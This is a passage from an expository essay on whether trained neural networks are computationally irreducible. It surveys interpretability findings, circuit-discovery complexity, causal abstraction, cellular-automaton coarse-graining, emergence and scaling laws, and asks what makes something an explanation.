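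To see whether this happens in practice, the researchers trained a second autoencoder to break down 49,152 features into combinations of only 2,304 simpler units. A feature for Albert Einstein split into units for science, famous people, Germany, astronomy, electricity and words starting with E. Each feature used about four units on average. Given descriptions of a feature's units, a language model picked the right feature out of five 73% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. But the units accounted for only 55% of the variation among the features. Some of the rest probably matters, since Max Planck was also a famous German scientist and the network has to distinguish him from Einstein.

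These results count against the idea that sparse autoencoders have found the basic parts of a network, but they don't show that the network has no parts. The number 12 can be factored as 2 × 6 or 3 × 4, so having more than one decomposition doesn't make something indivisible. But 12 also has a single factorisation into primes, 2 × 2 × 3, and a canonical list of features would be similar. Leask and colleagues aren't sure that such a list exists. They recommend trying lists of several lengths and using whichever suits the task. They studied only two fairly small language models.

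### Features that do not split

Some features are irreducible in a technical sense. The definition that Bereska and Gavves report comes from another paper led by Joshua Engels, *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (Engels, Michaud and colleagues, 2024). It applies to features that take several numbers to specify. Such a feature is reducible if its coordinates can be rotated or shifted so that the numbers split into two groups, a and b, that are either statistically independent or never active together. Independence means that p(a, b) = p(a)·p(b), so knowing a doesn't help predict b. A feature that can't be split in either way is irreducible.

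A place's position on a map, for example, is a feature with independent parts, latitude and longitude. A dog's breed can split into features that never occur together, one for each breed.

In several language models, the days of the week lie in order around a circle, as the numbers do in networks that learn modular addition. We can't split this circle into two coordinates that are independent, or that are non-zero only one at a time. If we place Monday at the far right, its horizontal coordinate is 1 and its vertical coordinate is 0. Knowing one coordinate tells us a lot about the other, because every day has to be on the circle, and both coordinates are non-zero for the other six days. Rotating the circle doesn't make the split possible.

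Real activity is too messy to meet these conditions exactly, so Engels and colleagues scored how close each feature came. They sorted GPT-2's features into 1,000 groups by similarity and ranked the groups by how irreducible they were. The groups for days, years and months ranked 9th, 15th and 28th.

They also tested whether models use the circles, with 49 problems such as "Two days from Monday is" and 144 similar problems about months. Mistral 7B solved 31 of the weekday problems and 125 of the month problems, and Llama 3 8B solved 29 and 143. They then moved the activity for the starting day to another day's place on the circle and ablated the rest of that activity. In early layers, this shifted the model towards the answer for the new day almost as much as replacing all of the layer's activity did.

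This feature is irreducible because its two coordinates have to be read together, like those of the tip of a clock hand, but it is easy to understand because the angle encodes the day. Having the feature isn't enough to solve weekday problems. GPT-2 has the same circles but solved only 8 of the 49 problems, when guessing would solve about 7.

The definition also depends on the text the model is given. Suppose a model were given only text about towns on the coast of a round island. The towns' latitudes and longitudes would form a circle, so a town's position would become an irreducible feature even if the model stored places the same way as before. Engels and colleagues acknowledge that their definition is purely statistical and isn't based on interventions. They found few interpretable irreducible features and don't know whether few exist or their method misses most of them.

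### Arithmetic by thousands of rules of thumb

The networks trained only on modular addition had a neat method. General language models seem to do ordinary arithmetic much less tidily, according to *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* by Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024). They studied four models, mainly Llama 3 8B, on short problems such as "226 − 68 =".

They first looked for the parts that matter by replacing each part's activity, one part at a time, with its activity on a different problem. A few attention heads move the numbers and the operation to the end of the text, and feed-forward layers in the second half of the model produce the answer. When they ablated everything else, the correct answer kept 96% of its score, on a scale where 0 is the score with every part ablated. About 200 neurons in each of the later layers, 1.5% of the total, were enough.

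Many of these neurons follow simple rules. One is active in subtractions whose result is between 150 and 180, and it raises the scores of the numbers in that range. Others respond when one of the numbers in the problem is in a certain range. Several rules together can give the answer, even though no single one does. Suppose one rule favours answers from 150 to 180, a second favours answers ending in 8, and a third favours answers that leave a remainder of 2 when divided by 3. The first two rules leave 158, 168 and 178, and only 158 satisfies the third.

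Nikankin and colleagues call this a "bag of heuristics". They matched 91% of the 3,200 most important neurons for each operation to at least one type of rule. The match can be loose, because a neuron counts if about 60% of the problems that activate it most fit the rule. They also looked for the circuit using only problems the model got right, so the 96% doesn't measure how well the circuit explains the model's mistakes.

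The model's behaviour here can be explained, but only at length. It is true that the model adds up the votes of many rules, but to predict which problems it will get wrong, we would need the rules themselves, thousands of them for each operation. This supports Hendrycks and Hiscott's view that a model's behaviour in unusual cases may not fit into a summary that anyone could hold in mind. It doesn't support the idea that the behaviour has no parts, because we can describe what most of the important neurons do.

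### Trained networks and hand-built ones

Comparing a trained network with a hand-built one that does the same task might show whether training produces a tangle that an engineer would avoid. *The Tangled Web They Weave* (Bleher, 2026) compares tiny networks that determine which quarter of a plane a point lies in. The hand-built networks have seven or eight hidden neurons, each with a known function.

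Bleher suppressed neurons singly and in groups and recorded which other neurons changed as a result. Linked neurons formed chains of up to three in the hand-built networks and up to five in the trained ones. The trained networks had up to 365 of these links and chains for a single set of inputs, while the hand-built ones never had more than 23. (The same neurons in a different order can count again.)

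Untrained networks with random weights had similar numbers, so the extra links may have been there before training began. For one of the two designs, five of twelve tests on untrained networks gave a larger total than the trained network had for the same quarter of the plane. The comparison therefore mainly shows that the hand-built networks are unusually tidy, not that learning creates irreducible interactions.

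The test also doesn't show that the groups are non-additive, because it checks whether suppressing several neurons together affects another neuron but doesn't compare this with the effects of suppressing them separately. Bleher notes this and leaves the question open.

To keep the activity realistic, Bleher suppresses chosen neurons by gradually changing the network's input until they switch off. But two neurons that respond to the same property of the input can then appear linked even if neither influences the other. Some of the links run from a later layer back to an earlier one, and these can't be direct influences in this kind of network.

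### Very small networks that nobody fully understands

Even small networks can be hard to explain. In January 2026, the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit that works on the theory of AI alignment, released AlgZoo, a collection of networks with between 8 and 1,408 weights. The networks perform simple tasks, such as finding the position of the second-largest number in a list. ARC's researchers said the largest one they more or less fully understood had 32 weights. After substantial effort, they still couldn't fully explain another with 432 weights.

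ARC's standard is roughly that a full explanation should let us work out a network's accuracy from its weights at least as efficiently as we could estimate it by trying random inputs. This resembles the compact proofs of Gross and colleagues. Most explanations researchers give for larger networks would probably fail ARC's standard.

At 32 bits each, the 432 weights take up 1,728 bytes, about as much as a page of text. This short description is complete but doesn't explain the network, so incompressibility isn't the obstacle here, and Hendrycks and Hiscott's comparison of terabytes with a kilobyte doesn't apply. There might be no simpler account of the network, but a few researchers failing to find one is weak evidence for that.

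ARC's researchers assume that such explanations usually exist. The idea comes from the mathematician Timothy Gowers, who suggested that an apparent outrageous coincidence in mathematics normally has a reason. Eric Neyman of ARC turned this into a precise conjecture in *A computational no-coincidence principle* (2025).

The conjecture concerns reversible circuits, which turn each string of bits into a string of the same length, with no two inputs giving the same output. Take a random circuit that works on 30 bits. About a million inputs end in ten zeros, and each has about a 1 in 1,024 chance of producing an output that also ends in ten zeros. We would therefore expect about 1,000 such outputs. If the outputs were independent, the chance of there being none would be roughly 1 in 10⁴⁴⁵. If we found a circuit with none, we would suspect that its structure prevented them.

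Neyman conjectures that every circuit with this property has fairly short evidence of the property that a fixed program can check quickly. For at least 99% of random circuits, the program must reject any supposed evidence, which rules out a program that accepts everything.

If something similar holds for neural networks, it would count against Wolfram's view that a trained network works because it happens to fit, with no further mechanism to find. A network that gets nearly every unseen example right does something that random weights would almost never do, so its structure should contain a reason. But the conjecture is unproved, and it concerns circuits rather than networks. Even if it holds, the reason would be easy to check but might still be extremely hard to find. The reason could also be long by human standards. For example, if a network has memorised 50,000 random labels, the explanation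 for its perfect score has to include those labels.

### What nobody can prove, and what may be too hard to find

If a "simpler" account of part of a network means a shorter description, then in general no one can prove that there isn't one. Gregory Chaitin showed this in the 1970s. His argument uses a program that goes through every possible proof from a fixed set of axioms until it finds a proof that some particular string has no description shorter than a billion bits, then prints that string. The program is far shorter than a billion bits. If it ever printed a string, the program would be a short description of that string, and the proof would be wrong. So if the axioms never prove anything false, they can't prove that any string lacks a description shorter than a billion bits.

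We can still be almost certain that a long record of fair coin tosses is incompressible, because every sequence is equally likely. We can't be that certain about a trained network, because training makes some outcomes more likely than others.

Even when an explanation exists, it can be hard to find. In *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2024) analysed many versions of the search for circuits in simple feed-forward networks, such as finding the smallest set of neurons that is sufficient for the network's output. They proved that many of these problems are intractable, so probably no method can solve them quickly in every case. Many remain intractable even if an approximate answer will do.

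Some less ambitious searches are easy. Suppose we remove a network's neurons one at a time in a fixed order. The network works at the start and fails once no neurons are left, so at some point removing a single neuron breaks it. We can find such a point among a million neurons in about 20 tests by testing the halfway point and repeatedly halving the range. The circuit just before that point works and contains at least one neuron it needs, although it may contain many others that it doesn't.

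Intractability is different from irreducibility. The product of two secret 300-digit primes can be broken into those two factors, and anyone who knows them can quickly check this by multiplying. But nobody has a practical way to find them from the product alone. A network could likewise have a clear explanation that we never discover.

The proofs also concern the worst case. To show that a problem is intractable, researchers typically construct networks whose weights encode a hard logical puzzle, so that finding the circuit would solve it. Nothing suggests that ordinary training produces such networks, and Mingard and colleagues found evidence that it favours simple functions. Finding the best weights for a ReLU network is also intractable in the worst case, but people train useful networks every day without needing the best weights. Interpretability researchers similarly don't need the smallest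 circuit, or one that works for every possible input.

No one has proved that trained networks avoid the hard cases, and a search that returns a plausible circuit may have missed a much smaller one.

### If any translation counts

So far we have discussed the risk of calling something irreducible when it has an explanation we haven't found. We can also make the opposite mistake and accept an explanation that gives us no information about the network.

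Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, discuss networks that determine whether two pairs of objects are alike, meaning that both pairs contain matching objects or neither does. An obvious algorithm checks whether the objects in each pair match and then compares the two results. What would it mean for a network to use this algorithm?

Their answer is causal abstraction, which requires a translation from the network's activity to the algorithm's variables, such as whether the second pair matches. The translation must also hold when we intervene on the network. If we replace the activity that stands for "the second pair matches" with the activity for "the second pair doesn't match", the network's answer must change as the algorithm's would.

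In a network trained on this task, Geiger and other colleagues had earlier failed to find groups of neurons that corresponded to the variables. They succeeded once they rotated the coordinates, so that a variable could correspond to a direction in the activity rather than to particular neurons. Some translation is therefore necessary, which raises the question of which translations to allow.

Sutter and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that we can't allow every possible translation between a network's internal states and an algorithm's variables. If the translation can be as complicated as we like, then any network that does a task correctly implements every algorithm for that task, given a few mild conditions. The network must be large enough for the algorithm to fit, and its layers must roughly preserve the differences between inputs. The philosophers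 Hilary Putnam and John Searle had raised similar objections to earlier theories of what it means for a physical object to run a program.

The translation can do the computation that we attribute to the network, because a layer that preserves all the information about the input contains enough to work out any intermediate result. For example, imagine a circuit that computes only whether the first pair matches and the final answer, which is whether the pairs are alike (both match or neither does). It never stores whether the second pair matches, but we can deduce this. If the pairs are alike, the second pair matches exactly when the first does, and if they aren't, it matches exactly when the first doesn't. We can therefore define "the second pair matches" as a combination of the two stored values, and claim that the circuit uses the obvious algorithm.

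Geiger and colleagues show that this translation even handles interventions. But to set "the first pair matches" to a chosen value without disturbing "the second pair matches", we have to change one stored value and also rewire how the circuit computes the other.

If such translations count as explanations, no successful network is irreducible, and the claim that networks can be decomposed is trivially true. A successful decomposition is evidence about a network only if the attempt could have failed.

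Geiger and colleagues accept the theorem. They even grant that the network implements all of these algorithms in a minimal sense, since each translation gives us, at least in principle, a way to control the network. But they deny that every implementation is a good explanation. We almost always want to predict what a network will do with new inputs or after further training, as well as understand what it does with the inputs we have already tested.

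Suppose the network has learned the task with shapes and faces, and we then give it arrows pointing up or down. If it really compares each pair and then compares the results, it only has to recognise whether two arrows match, and the rest of the algorithm should work as before. A contrived translation fitted to shapes and faces gives us no reason to expect this. Huang and colleagues (2025) located variables in language models using only linear translations, and found that the variables helped to predict how the models would do on altered versions of a task.

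This reply is sensible, but it doesn't give a general rule for which translations to allow. Geiger and colleagues think the right restriction may differ between brains and artificial networks, and between tasks. Linear translations have worked well so far, and Geiger and colleagues knew of no pretrained large language model in which researchers had found a variable that needed a non-linear translation. However, researchers have mostly looked for linear translations. Csordás and colleagues (2024) found a non-linear code in small recurrent networks trained to repeat sequences. It stores a symbol's position in the sequence as the size of a vector and the symbol's identity as the vector's direction.

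Sutter and colleagues' experiments suggest that a contrived translation can also be recognised by how much computation it takes. They had great difficulty finding some of the translations that their theorem proves must exist, even with multi-layer networks trained to find them. A translation that takes this much computation should count towards the length of the explanation. The clock method passes this test easily because its translation is a few sines and cosines. If a translation is as complicated as the network itself, the explanation is no simpler than the network.

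## Does irreducible detail rule out explanation at a higher level?

An explanation can also be simpler than the network because it leaves things out. We can work out the pressure of a gas from its volume, temperature and amount without following a single molecule. Similarly, a network might be impossible to follow neuron by neuron and still have a short explanation at a larger scale.

Wolfram infers from computational irreducibility that we can't expect a "general narrative explanation" of what a machine learning system does, or a traditional mathematical science of such systems, except where pockets of reducibility turn up. But computational irreducibility concerns the exact outcome of a process, and a rougher description might be much easier to get.

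### Blocks that follow a simpler rule

The physicists Israeli and Goldenfeld, in *On computational irreducibility and the predictability of complex physical systems*, used cellular automata to test whether irreducible detail rules out explanation at a higher level. They looked for coarse-grainings, which replace many detailed variables with fewer summary variables that still predict one another. They divided the row of cells into blocks, gave each block a single colour based on its contents, and checked whether the block colours followed a rule of their own.

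One of their examples is rule 146, which produces complicated, random-looking patterns. It is also one of the two rules in Wolfram's first learning grid. The table compares it with rule 128, under which every black region shrinks from both ends until it disappears. Black is 1 and white is 0.

| A cell and its two neighbours | 111 | 110 | 101 | 100 | 011 | 010 | 001 | 000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
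| Next colour under rule 146 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Next colour under rule 128 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Suppose that after one step of rule 146, three neighbouring cells are black. Their colours came from five cells, which form three overlapping groups of three, and each group must be 111, 100 or 001. The first group can't be 001, because the second would then start with 01, and none of the three patterns does. It can't be 100 either, because the second group would then have to be 001 and the third would start with 01. So the first group is 111, which forces the other two to be 111 as well. Three black cells can therefore come only from five black cells. By the same reasoning, those five can come only from seven black cells, and those seven only from nine.

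Now divide the row into blocks of three and call a block black only if all three of its cells are. After three steps, a block is black exactly when the nine cells in it and its two neighbouring blocks were all black at the start. This is rule 128, applied to blocks. If f is one step of rule 146, g is one step of rule 128 and C is the summary, then for every row of cells a,

C(f(f(f(a)))) = g(C(a))

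So we can predict the blocks with a shortcut, even if the individual cells have none. To find out whether a block will be black after 3,000 steps, we only need to check whether it and the 3,000 cells on each side of it are all black at the start. Running rule 146 instead would take about nine million cell updates.

The summary also removes the sensitivity to small changes. In a longer paper, *Coarse-graining of cellular automata, emergence, and the predictability of complex systems*, Israeli and Goldenfeld changed a few starting cells without changing the colour of any block. The difference spread through the pattern without limit, but the blocks evolved exactly as before.

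This example is limited evidence, because nobody has shown that rule 146 is computationally irreducible and the summary soon stops being useful. In a random row of a million cells, the longest black run is usually about 20 cells long and shrinks by two cells at every step, so within about ten steps every block is white and stays white. The cells keep producing complicated patterns, but the blocks contain no information about them.

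The shortcut also fails in Wolfram's grid, which mixes rule 146 with rule 4. If a lone black cell follows rule 4 and its neighbours follow rule 146, the cell stays black and both neighbours turn black, so one black cell becomes three.

### How common such summaries are

Israeli and Goldenfeld found coarse-grainings for 240 of the 256 simplest rules. The 16 exceptions include rule 30. They suspected that larger blocks would work for these too, but the search grows rapidly with block size. There are 65,534 ways to sort the possible contents of a four-cell block into black and white (leaving out the two that make every block the same colour), and over four billion for a five-cell block. *An Improved Algorithm for Coarse-Graining Cellular Automata* (2020) extended the search to blocks of seven cells but still found no coarse-graining for any of the 16 rules.

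The most striking success of higher-level description is also the least informative. Rule 110 can imitate any computer, so no method can answer every question about its long-run behaviour. Israeli and Goldenfeld take this as proof that the rule is irreducible, which is a looser standard than Zwirn and Delahaye's formal definition. Yet rule 110 never produces the sequence 01010, so the sequence can occur only in the starting row. If we call a five-cell block black when it contains this sequence and white otherwise, every block is white from the first step on. This prediction about an extremely complicated process is perfectly reliable but nearly worthless. When Israeli and Goldenfeld merged only those block contents whose differences never matter later, they got a 63-colour automaton that looks as complicated as rule 110 itself.

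Israeli and Goldenfeld argue that coarse-grainings should be common. If we treat each pair of cells as one block with four possible colours, the rule for blocks needs a table of 64 rows. Only about one in 16 million of the roughly 3 × 10³⁸ possible tables has a coarse-graining to two colours, but about a third of the 256 simplest rules have one at this block size. Their 64-row tables are far from random because an eight-row table determines everything in them. With larger blocks, the table grows enormously while its shortest description hardly grows, so it must be full of regularities. Israeli and Goldenfeld conjecture that almost every cellular automaton has a coarse-graining at a large enough scale. Their experiments support this, but they have no proof, and many of these coarse-grainings could be as empty as the one for rule 110.

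The argument also depends on every cell following the same short rule. In a trained network, each weight has its own value, so the network's large-scale behavior may not be simple.

### Whether it is the summary we want

Some coarse-grainings keep what we care about, at least in systems that are not very complicated, such as rule 184. This rule is a simple model of traffic on a one-lane road, in which a car (a black cell) moves one place to the right if that place is empty. If we record only how many cars each pair of places contains, this coarser description follows a rule of its own and still shows where the traffic jams are and how they move.

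A higher-level description can be easy to predict but leave out what we wanted to explain. Israeli and Goldenfeld made up an automaton that shows this. Each cell contains a letter and a digit. The letters follow rule 110 and the digits follow rule 128, and neither affects the other. The whole system is as complicated as rule 110. We can predict the digits easily by ignoring the letters, but this doesn't help us predict the letters.

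Wolfram makes the same reply about machine learning. He compares regularities such as smooth training curves to an EEG, a recording of the brain's overall electrical activity, and doubts we can learn from them how the system processes information. Israeli and Goldenfeld would partly agree. They say that which summaries are valid depends on the system, and that we choose among those according to our interests. So there may be no valid summary that answers our question.

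We can't conclude from irreducible details that no general account exists, but we can't assume that a useful one exists either. In *Setting the Demons Loose*, Tabatabaei Ghomi (2022) likewise argues that computational irreducibility doesn't guarantee unpredictability, or the kind of emergence that philosophers have tried to base on it. We have to study networks to find out whether they have useful summaries.

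### Emergence as a shorter description

Some researchers use "emergence" to mean almost the opposite of irreducibility. Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell (2025), in *Large Language Models and Emergence*, say that a system has emergent properties only if it has a new, shorter description that still predicts its behaviour. In their example, a full description of a fluid would need the position and momentum of every molecule, but fluid dynamics predicts the flow from a few bulk quantities.

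Bedau calls a large-scale property weakly emergent if it can be derived only by simulation. Krakauer and colleagues require an emergent property to have a simpler large-scale description. One system can satisfy both definitions, but usually not for the same property. If a short large-scale law predicts a property, and that law follows from the small-scale rule, then we can derive the property without simulation, so it isn't weakly emergent. The colours of the blocks under rule 146, for example, are emergent for Krakauer and colleagues but not for Bedau. Havlík calls a network's abilities emergent because nobody can derive them from its neurons. If those abilities really had no simpler description, they wouldn't be emergent under Krakauer and colleagues' definition.

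Their definition also requires researchers to look inside the network, because the shorter description must cover the mechanism, not just the results. The network that adds on a clock face seems to meet this standard, since ten patterns of activity account for what hundreds of neurons do. Krakauer and colleagues also discuss OthelloGPT, a transformer trained only on legal moves in the board game Othello. Researchers found that it had formed an internal record of the board. But a later study described this record as a large bag of heuristics, and Krakauer and colleagues consider the evidence that the model uses it to be weak. They also quote Anthropic researchers, who found that faithfully describing even simple responses from a language model seemed to require an overwhelmingly large causal graph.

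### Order from simple parts and order from the world

Krakauer and colleagues distinguish two ways a system can develop complicated order. In "knowledge-out" emergence, simple parts that are all alike produce it by interacting. For example, quartz produces a voltage when squeezed, although no single atom has this property and nobody designed it. In "knowledge-in" emergence, a system such as a brain or an economy takes in structure from a complicated environment, and its parts are adjusted one by one in the process.

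They put language models in the knowledge-in class, because training adjusts every weight separately to fit an enormous amount of human writing. So we can't conclude much from an impressive ability alone. The more of the world's structure the text contains, the less surprising it is that a model trained on it shows the same structure. In the extreme case, the model would copy every detail of its environment without ever forming a simpler internal description.

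This distinction weakens the analogy between networks and cellular automata. All of Rule 30's complexity comes from applying an eight-row table many times. The tangled patterns in Wolfram's grids must likewise come from the rules and the random mutations, because a target such as "last exactly 50 steps" contains hardly any information. A language model, by contrast, may be complicated mainly because it describes a complicated world.

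The boundary between the two classes isn't sharp. Krakauer and colleagues count flocks of birds as knowledge-in because birds evolved, but a flock will form if each bird follows three simple rules. Real language models also don't seem to be pure copiers, since Morris and colleagues found that models began to generalise once they had too much data to memorise.

### Laws for networks as a whole

In *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) collect large-scale regularities already found in how networks learn. They argue that these are the beginnings of a science, which they call learning mechanics. They agree with Wolfram about the details, since they consider it all but hopeless to track the individual weights of a practical network. They hope instead to predict averages and totals for training, as physics does for gases.

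Researchers can solve some simplified networks exactly, including purely linear ones, even though their training is non-linear. Take the smallest case, which computes w₂w₁x, and suppose that the correct answer is sx. If both weights start at the same small value and the inputs have a standard size, gradient descent with very small steps changes the product a = w₂w₁ at the rate

da/dt = 2a(s − a)

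The product a grows slowly at first because it is tiny, then faster, and levels off as it approaches s. It reaches half its final value at time ln(s/a₀ − 1)/(2s), where a₀ is its starting value. With a₀ = 0.001, this takes 1.04 units of time if s is 4 and 3.45 if s is 1. In a larger linear network, under suitable assumptions about the data and the starting weights, different parts of the task each follow a separate curve of this kind. If two parts have the values in this example, the network has learned less than 1% of the weaker part when it has half learned the stronger one.

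A deep linear network seems to learn in sudden steps, but we can calculate each step in advance. Networks with activation functions often learn simpler functions first in much the same way. However, Simon and colleagues say that exact solutions exist for only a few special cases that are non-linear in both the weights and the inputs.

Very wide networks can be solved too, if researchers set them up so that each weight hardly moves during training. The theory then predicts how well the network will do on new data. Unlike ordinary networks, though, these networks don't learn new features, and they tend to need more examples.

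Another regularity concerns the curvature of the loss. If the loss is ½λw², where λ is the curvature, a training step of size η changes w to (1 − ηλ)w. With η = 0.1, one step reaches the minimum if λ = 10, but if λ = 30, w becomes −2w and each step overshoots by more than the last. The overshooting grows in this way whenever λ is above 2/η. When researchers train ordinary networks on all the examples at every step, the greatest curvature typically rises until it is close to this limit, then stays near it, because overshooting pushes the weights towards flatter regions. If we average out the oscillations, the weights follow a smoother path that theory can predict well. Researchers still have to compute this path step by step, so the prediction is itself a simulation, though a coarser one. Nobody has a full explanation of why the curvature rises in realistic networks.

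### Scaling laws and shared representations

In the best-known laws, the loss on new data within a family of similar networks falls as a power of the number of weights, the amount of data or the computing used in training. The formula is L = cNᵏ, where L is the loss, N is one of those three quantities, c is a constant and k is negative. If k were −0.05, for example, every tenfold increase in N would reduce the loss by about 11%. Developers can use this relationship to estimate how well a large model will predict text before they train it.

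Simon and colleagues say that nobody knows for certain why the loss follows a power law, and no theory can reliably predict the exponent k for realistic networks, so researchers have to measure it on smaller ones. But the power law predicts the loss without tracking the weights, so it is a shortcut to one fact about the outcome of training. Developers can also find a good step size on a narrow network and use nearly the same one on a much wider network, if they scale the starting weights and the steps according to the theory.

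Different networks also tend to represent things in similar ways. As language models improve, their representations become more like those of image models. Image generators with quite different designs can produce nearly identical pictures from the same random noise. Wolfram's grids, by contrast, differed from one run to the next. If large networks converge, their shared structure probably comes from the data or from something else they have in common. But recent work cited by Simon and colleagues found that the apparent convergence depends heavily on how researchers measure similarity.

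### Answers to the view that a theory is impossible

Simon and colleagues respond to several arguments that there will be no useful theory of deep learning. One argument is that researchers have looked for such a theory for decades without finding it. Their reply is that deep learning has worked well for only a short time, that many more people now study it, and that most sciences took decades to develop. These are good reasons to keep looking but not much evidence that researchers will find a theory.

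Another objection is that the networks theorists understand are primitive compared with large language models. Simon and colleagues accept that building up to language models will take a long time, but point out that theories of small parts, such as how to choose the step size, are already useful. Some critics say that we need a theory of data instead, and Simon and colleagues reply that we need both. They also doubt that AI will solve the problem first on its own. They expect progress to come from people working with AI, and think that people will need a theory they can understand to oversee AI systems.

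Wolfram makes none of these objections. The existing laws are general, mathematical and often accurate, which makes them a better answer to him than these replies. They show that irreducible details still leave something for a general science to find. His doubt about whether we can learn what we want to know from such laws is harder to answer.

### What the laws do not predict

A scaling law predicts a model's average loss over all the text in a test, and a particular capability may hardly affect that average. Suppose one token in 100,000 is the answer to a sum with a thousand equally likely answers. A model that goes from guessing to always being right reduces its loss on those tokens by about 6.9 (the natural logarithm of 1,000), but its average loss by only about 0.00007. Anyone watching the average would miss the change, and two models with the same average could differ completely in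 their arithmetic.

Simon and colleagues discuss the objection that a model's high-level behaviour is what matters, and that their kind of theory is too fine-grained to describe it. They divide the study of networks into physics (learning mechanics), biology (mechanistic interpretability) and psychology (capabilities, personality and goals), and describe psychology as the furthest from their own work. Hendrycks and Hiscott prefer to study models at a high level. These levels could fit together well, but so far the laws at the physical level predict almost nothing about which capabilities a model will have.

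Interpretability results are a better answer to Wolfram. The clock method is a simpler description of a network, and it describes exactly the capability we wanted to explain. But it describes one small network, and nobody has shown that most capabilities of large models have similar descriptions.

### Abilities that appear suddenly

Some capabilities seem to appear suddenly as models grow. In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022), Wei and colleagues called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, so nobody could have predicted it by extrapolating from the smaller models' results. Krakauer and colleagues give the example of three-digit addition. A model with 6 billion weights got 1% of the answers right, one with 13 billion got 8%, and one with 175 billion got 80%.

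Schaeffer and colleagues (2023) argued that some of these jumps come from how researchers score the answers. If answers have four digits and only a perfect answer counts, a model that gets each digit right 32% of the time gets about 1% of answers right. At 53% per digit it gets about 8%, and at 95% it gets about 81%. So a fairly steady improvement per digit can look like a jump in the score. Krakauer and colleagues note that other studies have cast doubt on whether this explanation works in general. Another proposed explanation for the jumps is that larger models are better at following instructions and learning from the examples in a prompt.

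Du and colleagues (2024) compared models by their loss instead of their size. On some tasks, performance stayed close to guessing until the loss fell below a threshold, even when they used a smoother score. If this is right, developers could use a scaling law to predict when a model will reach the threshold. But they would have to know the threshold first, and the obvious way to find it is to train a model that crosses it.

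This dispute has little to do with irreducibility, because failing to predict a large model from smaller ones is different from failing to explain it once we have it. The linear network above has an exact formula even though it learns in sudden steps, and a skill that improves smoothly could still come from a mechanism that nobody understands. Krakauer and colleagues compare a sudden ability to a computer program that doesn't work until someone adds the last loop. The programmer can explain every line of that program despite the jump in performance.

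## Is irreducibility an explanation of what a network can do?

Someone who asks why a network can recognise cats may want to know why this particular network can do it, why training produced such a network, or why people find the network so hard to understand. Irreducibility might answer one of these questions but not the others. A proof that no short summary of a network's workings exists would explain why nobody had written one, but not why the network can recognise cats.

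### Two tests for an explanation

According to the philosopher of science Woodward (1997), we explain an outcome by working out what it depends on and how it would have changed if those things had been different. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Approaches to Scientific Explanation* gives the example of a man who takes birth control pills and doesn't become pregnant. He wouldn't have become pregnant without the pills either, so they don't explain why he didn't.

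To apply this test to a network, we change one factor, keep the others fixed, and see whether the capability changes. We can also compare systems that have the capability with systems that lack it. If a factor is equally present in both groups, it can't explain the difference between them, although the capability may still depend on it. For example, if one house burns down and the house next door doesn't, oxygen can't explain the difference, because both houses contained it. Oxygen is still an enabling condition, because neither house could have burned without it.

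For Hitchcock and Woodward, a law explains an outcome by showing what it depends on, and covering more cases doesn't add to that. We could join Galileo's law of falling bodies to Boyle's law of gases and get a single law that covers both, but we would learn nothing more about why a gas has the pressure it has. So on their account, the fact that many things may be irreducible, including weather, ecosystems and brains, doesn't make irreducibility a better explanation.

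### Four systems made of non-linear steps

A capable trained network applies many non-linear steps in a row, as do an untrained network with random weights large enough to make it chaotic, a network that has memorised random labels, and the hash function SHA-256.

SHA-256 is a hash function, a procedure that turns a file into a short fingerprint, in this case 256 bits long. People use it to check that nobody has altered a file. It splits the file into blocks of 512 bits and puts each block through 64 rounds of simple operations, such as moving bits along and adding numbers. One operation takes three bits and returns the value that at least two of them share. If s is the sum of the three bits, two ReLU neurons can do this:

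ReLU(s − 1) − ReLU(s − 2)

ReLU neurons can carry out all the other operations, so we could write SHA-256 as a deep ReLU network. Changing one bit of the file changes about half the bits of the fingerprint, and nobody knows a practical way to find a file with a given fingerprint.

| System | Many non-linear steps? | Known shortcut to its outputs? | Can recognise or predict new cases? |
|---|---|---|---|
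| Untrained network | Yes | No | No |
| Network fitted to random labels | Yes | Only for its training examples | No |
| SHA-256 | Yes | No | No |
| Capable trained network | Yes | For some small networks | Yes |

Non-linearity and apparent irreducibility therefore don't separate the capable network from the other two. Incompressibility doesn't either, because neither of them can recognise a cat, although the random labels have no short description and a program of a few dozen lines can compute SHA-256.

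A computation with no known shortcut may still have one, so nobody can rule out that only the capable network is truly irreducible. But SHA-256 is a much better candidate than the network for having no shortcut, since its designers tried to leave none and many people would profit from finding one.

SHA-256 is very good at producing fingerprints that nobody can forge, and its lack of shortcuts explains this. Researchers have found pairs of inputs with the same fingerprint for versions with about half the rounds, so the number of rounds matters. Irreducibility can therefore explain success at a task if the task is to be unpredictable. Recognising cats is nearly the opposite task, because the network has to give the same answer to thousands of very different pictures, while SHA-256 produces unrelated fingerprints for two files that differ by one bit.

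We can also change a network's fine detail and test whether it can still do the task. Nanda and colleagues replaced most of the ReLU neurons in their addition network with simple formulas, and its accuracy stayed the same. Image models kept most of their accuracy after researchers rounded away most of the digits in each weight. In these cases, the detail that looked most irreducible made little difference. But Engels and colleagues found that some of the activity researchers can't yet explain affects a language model's predictions.

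The closest comparison is between the same network at two points in training. A network that groks has the same neurons and activation functions before and after it learns to generalise, but its complexity typically decreases over that period, as *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) points out. In *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) define structure as compressibility and argue that networks generalise to the extent that they learn the structure of the world. If so, reducibility would explain the capability.

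Even if a network has a shorter description, we may not be able to understand that description. A zip file is shorter than the original document but no easier to read. Ayonrinde and Jaburi describe their "Principle of Explanatory Optimism", the idea that people can understand the algorithms in generalising networks, as a conjecture.

### What an enabling condition can explain

Defenders of irreducibility can best reply by accepting that it is an enabling condition and arguing that enabling conditions can explain a great deal. Some good explanations only show why something is possible or impossible. One example, discussed in the Stanford Encyclopedia, is the puzzle of whether anyone could cross every bridge in Königsberg exactly once. Leonhard Euler showed that nobody could. A walker who enters a place has to leave it by a different bridge, except at the start and end of the walk, so at most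 two places can have an odd number of bridges. In Königsberg, all four places did, which explains why every route failed.

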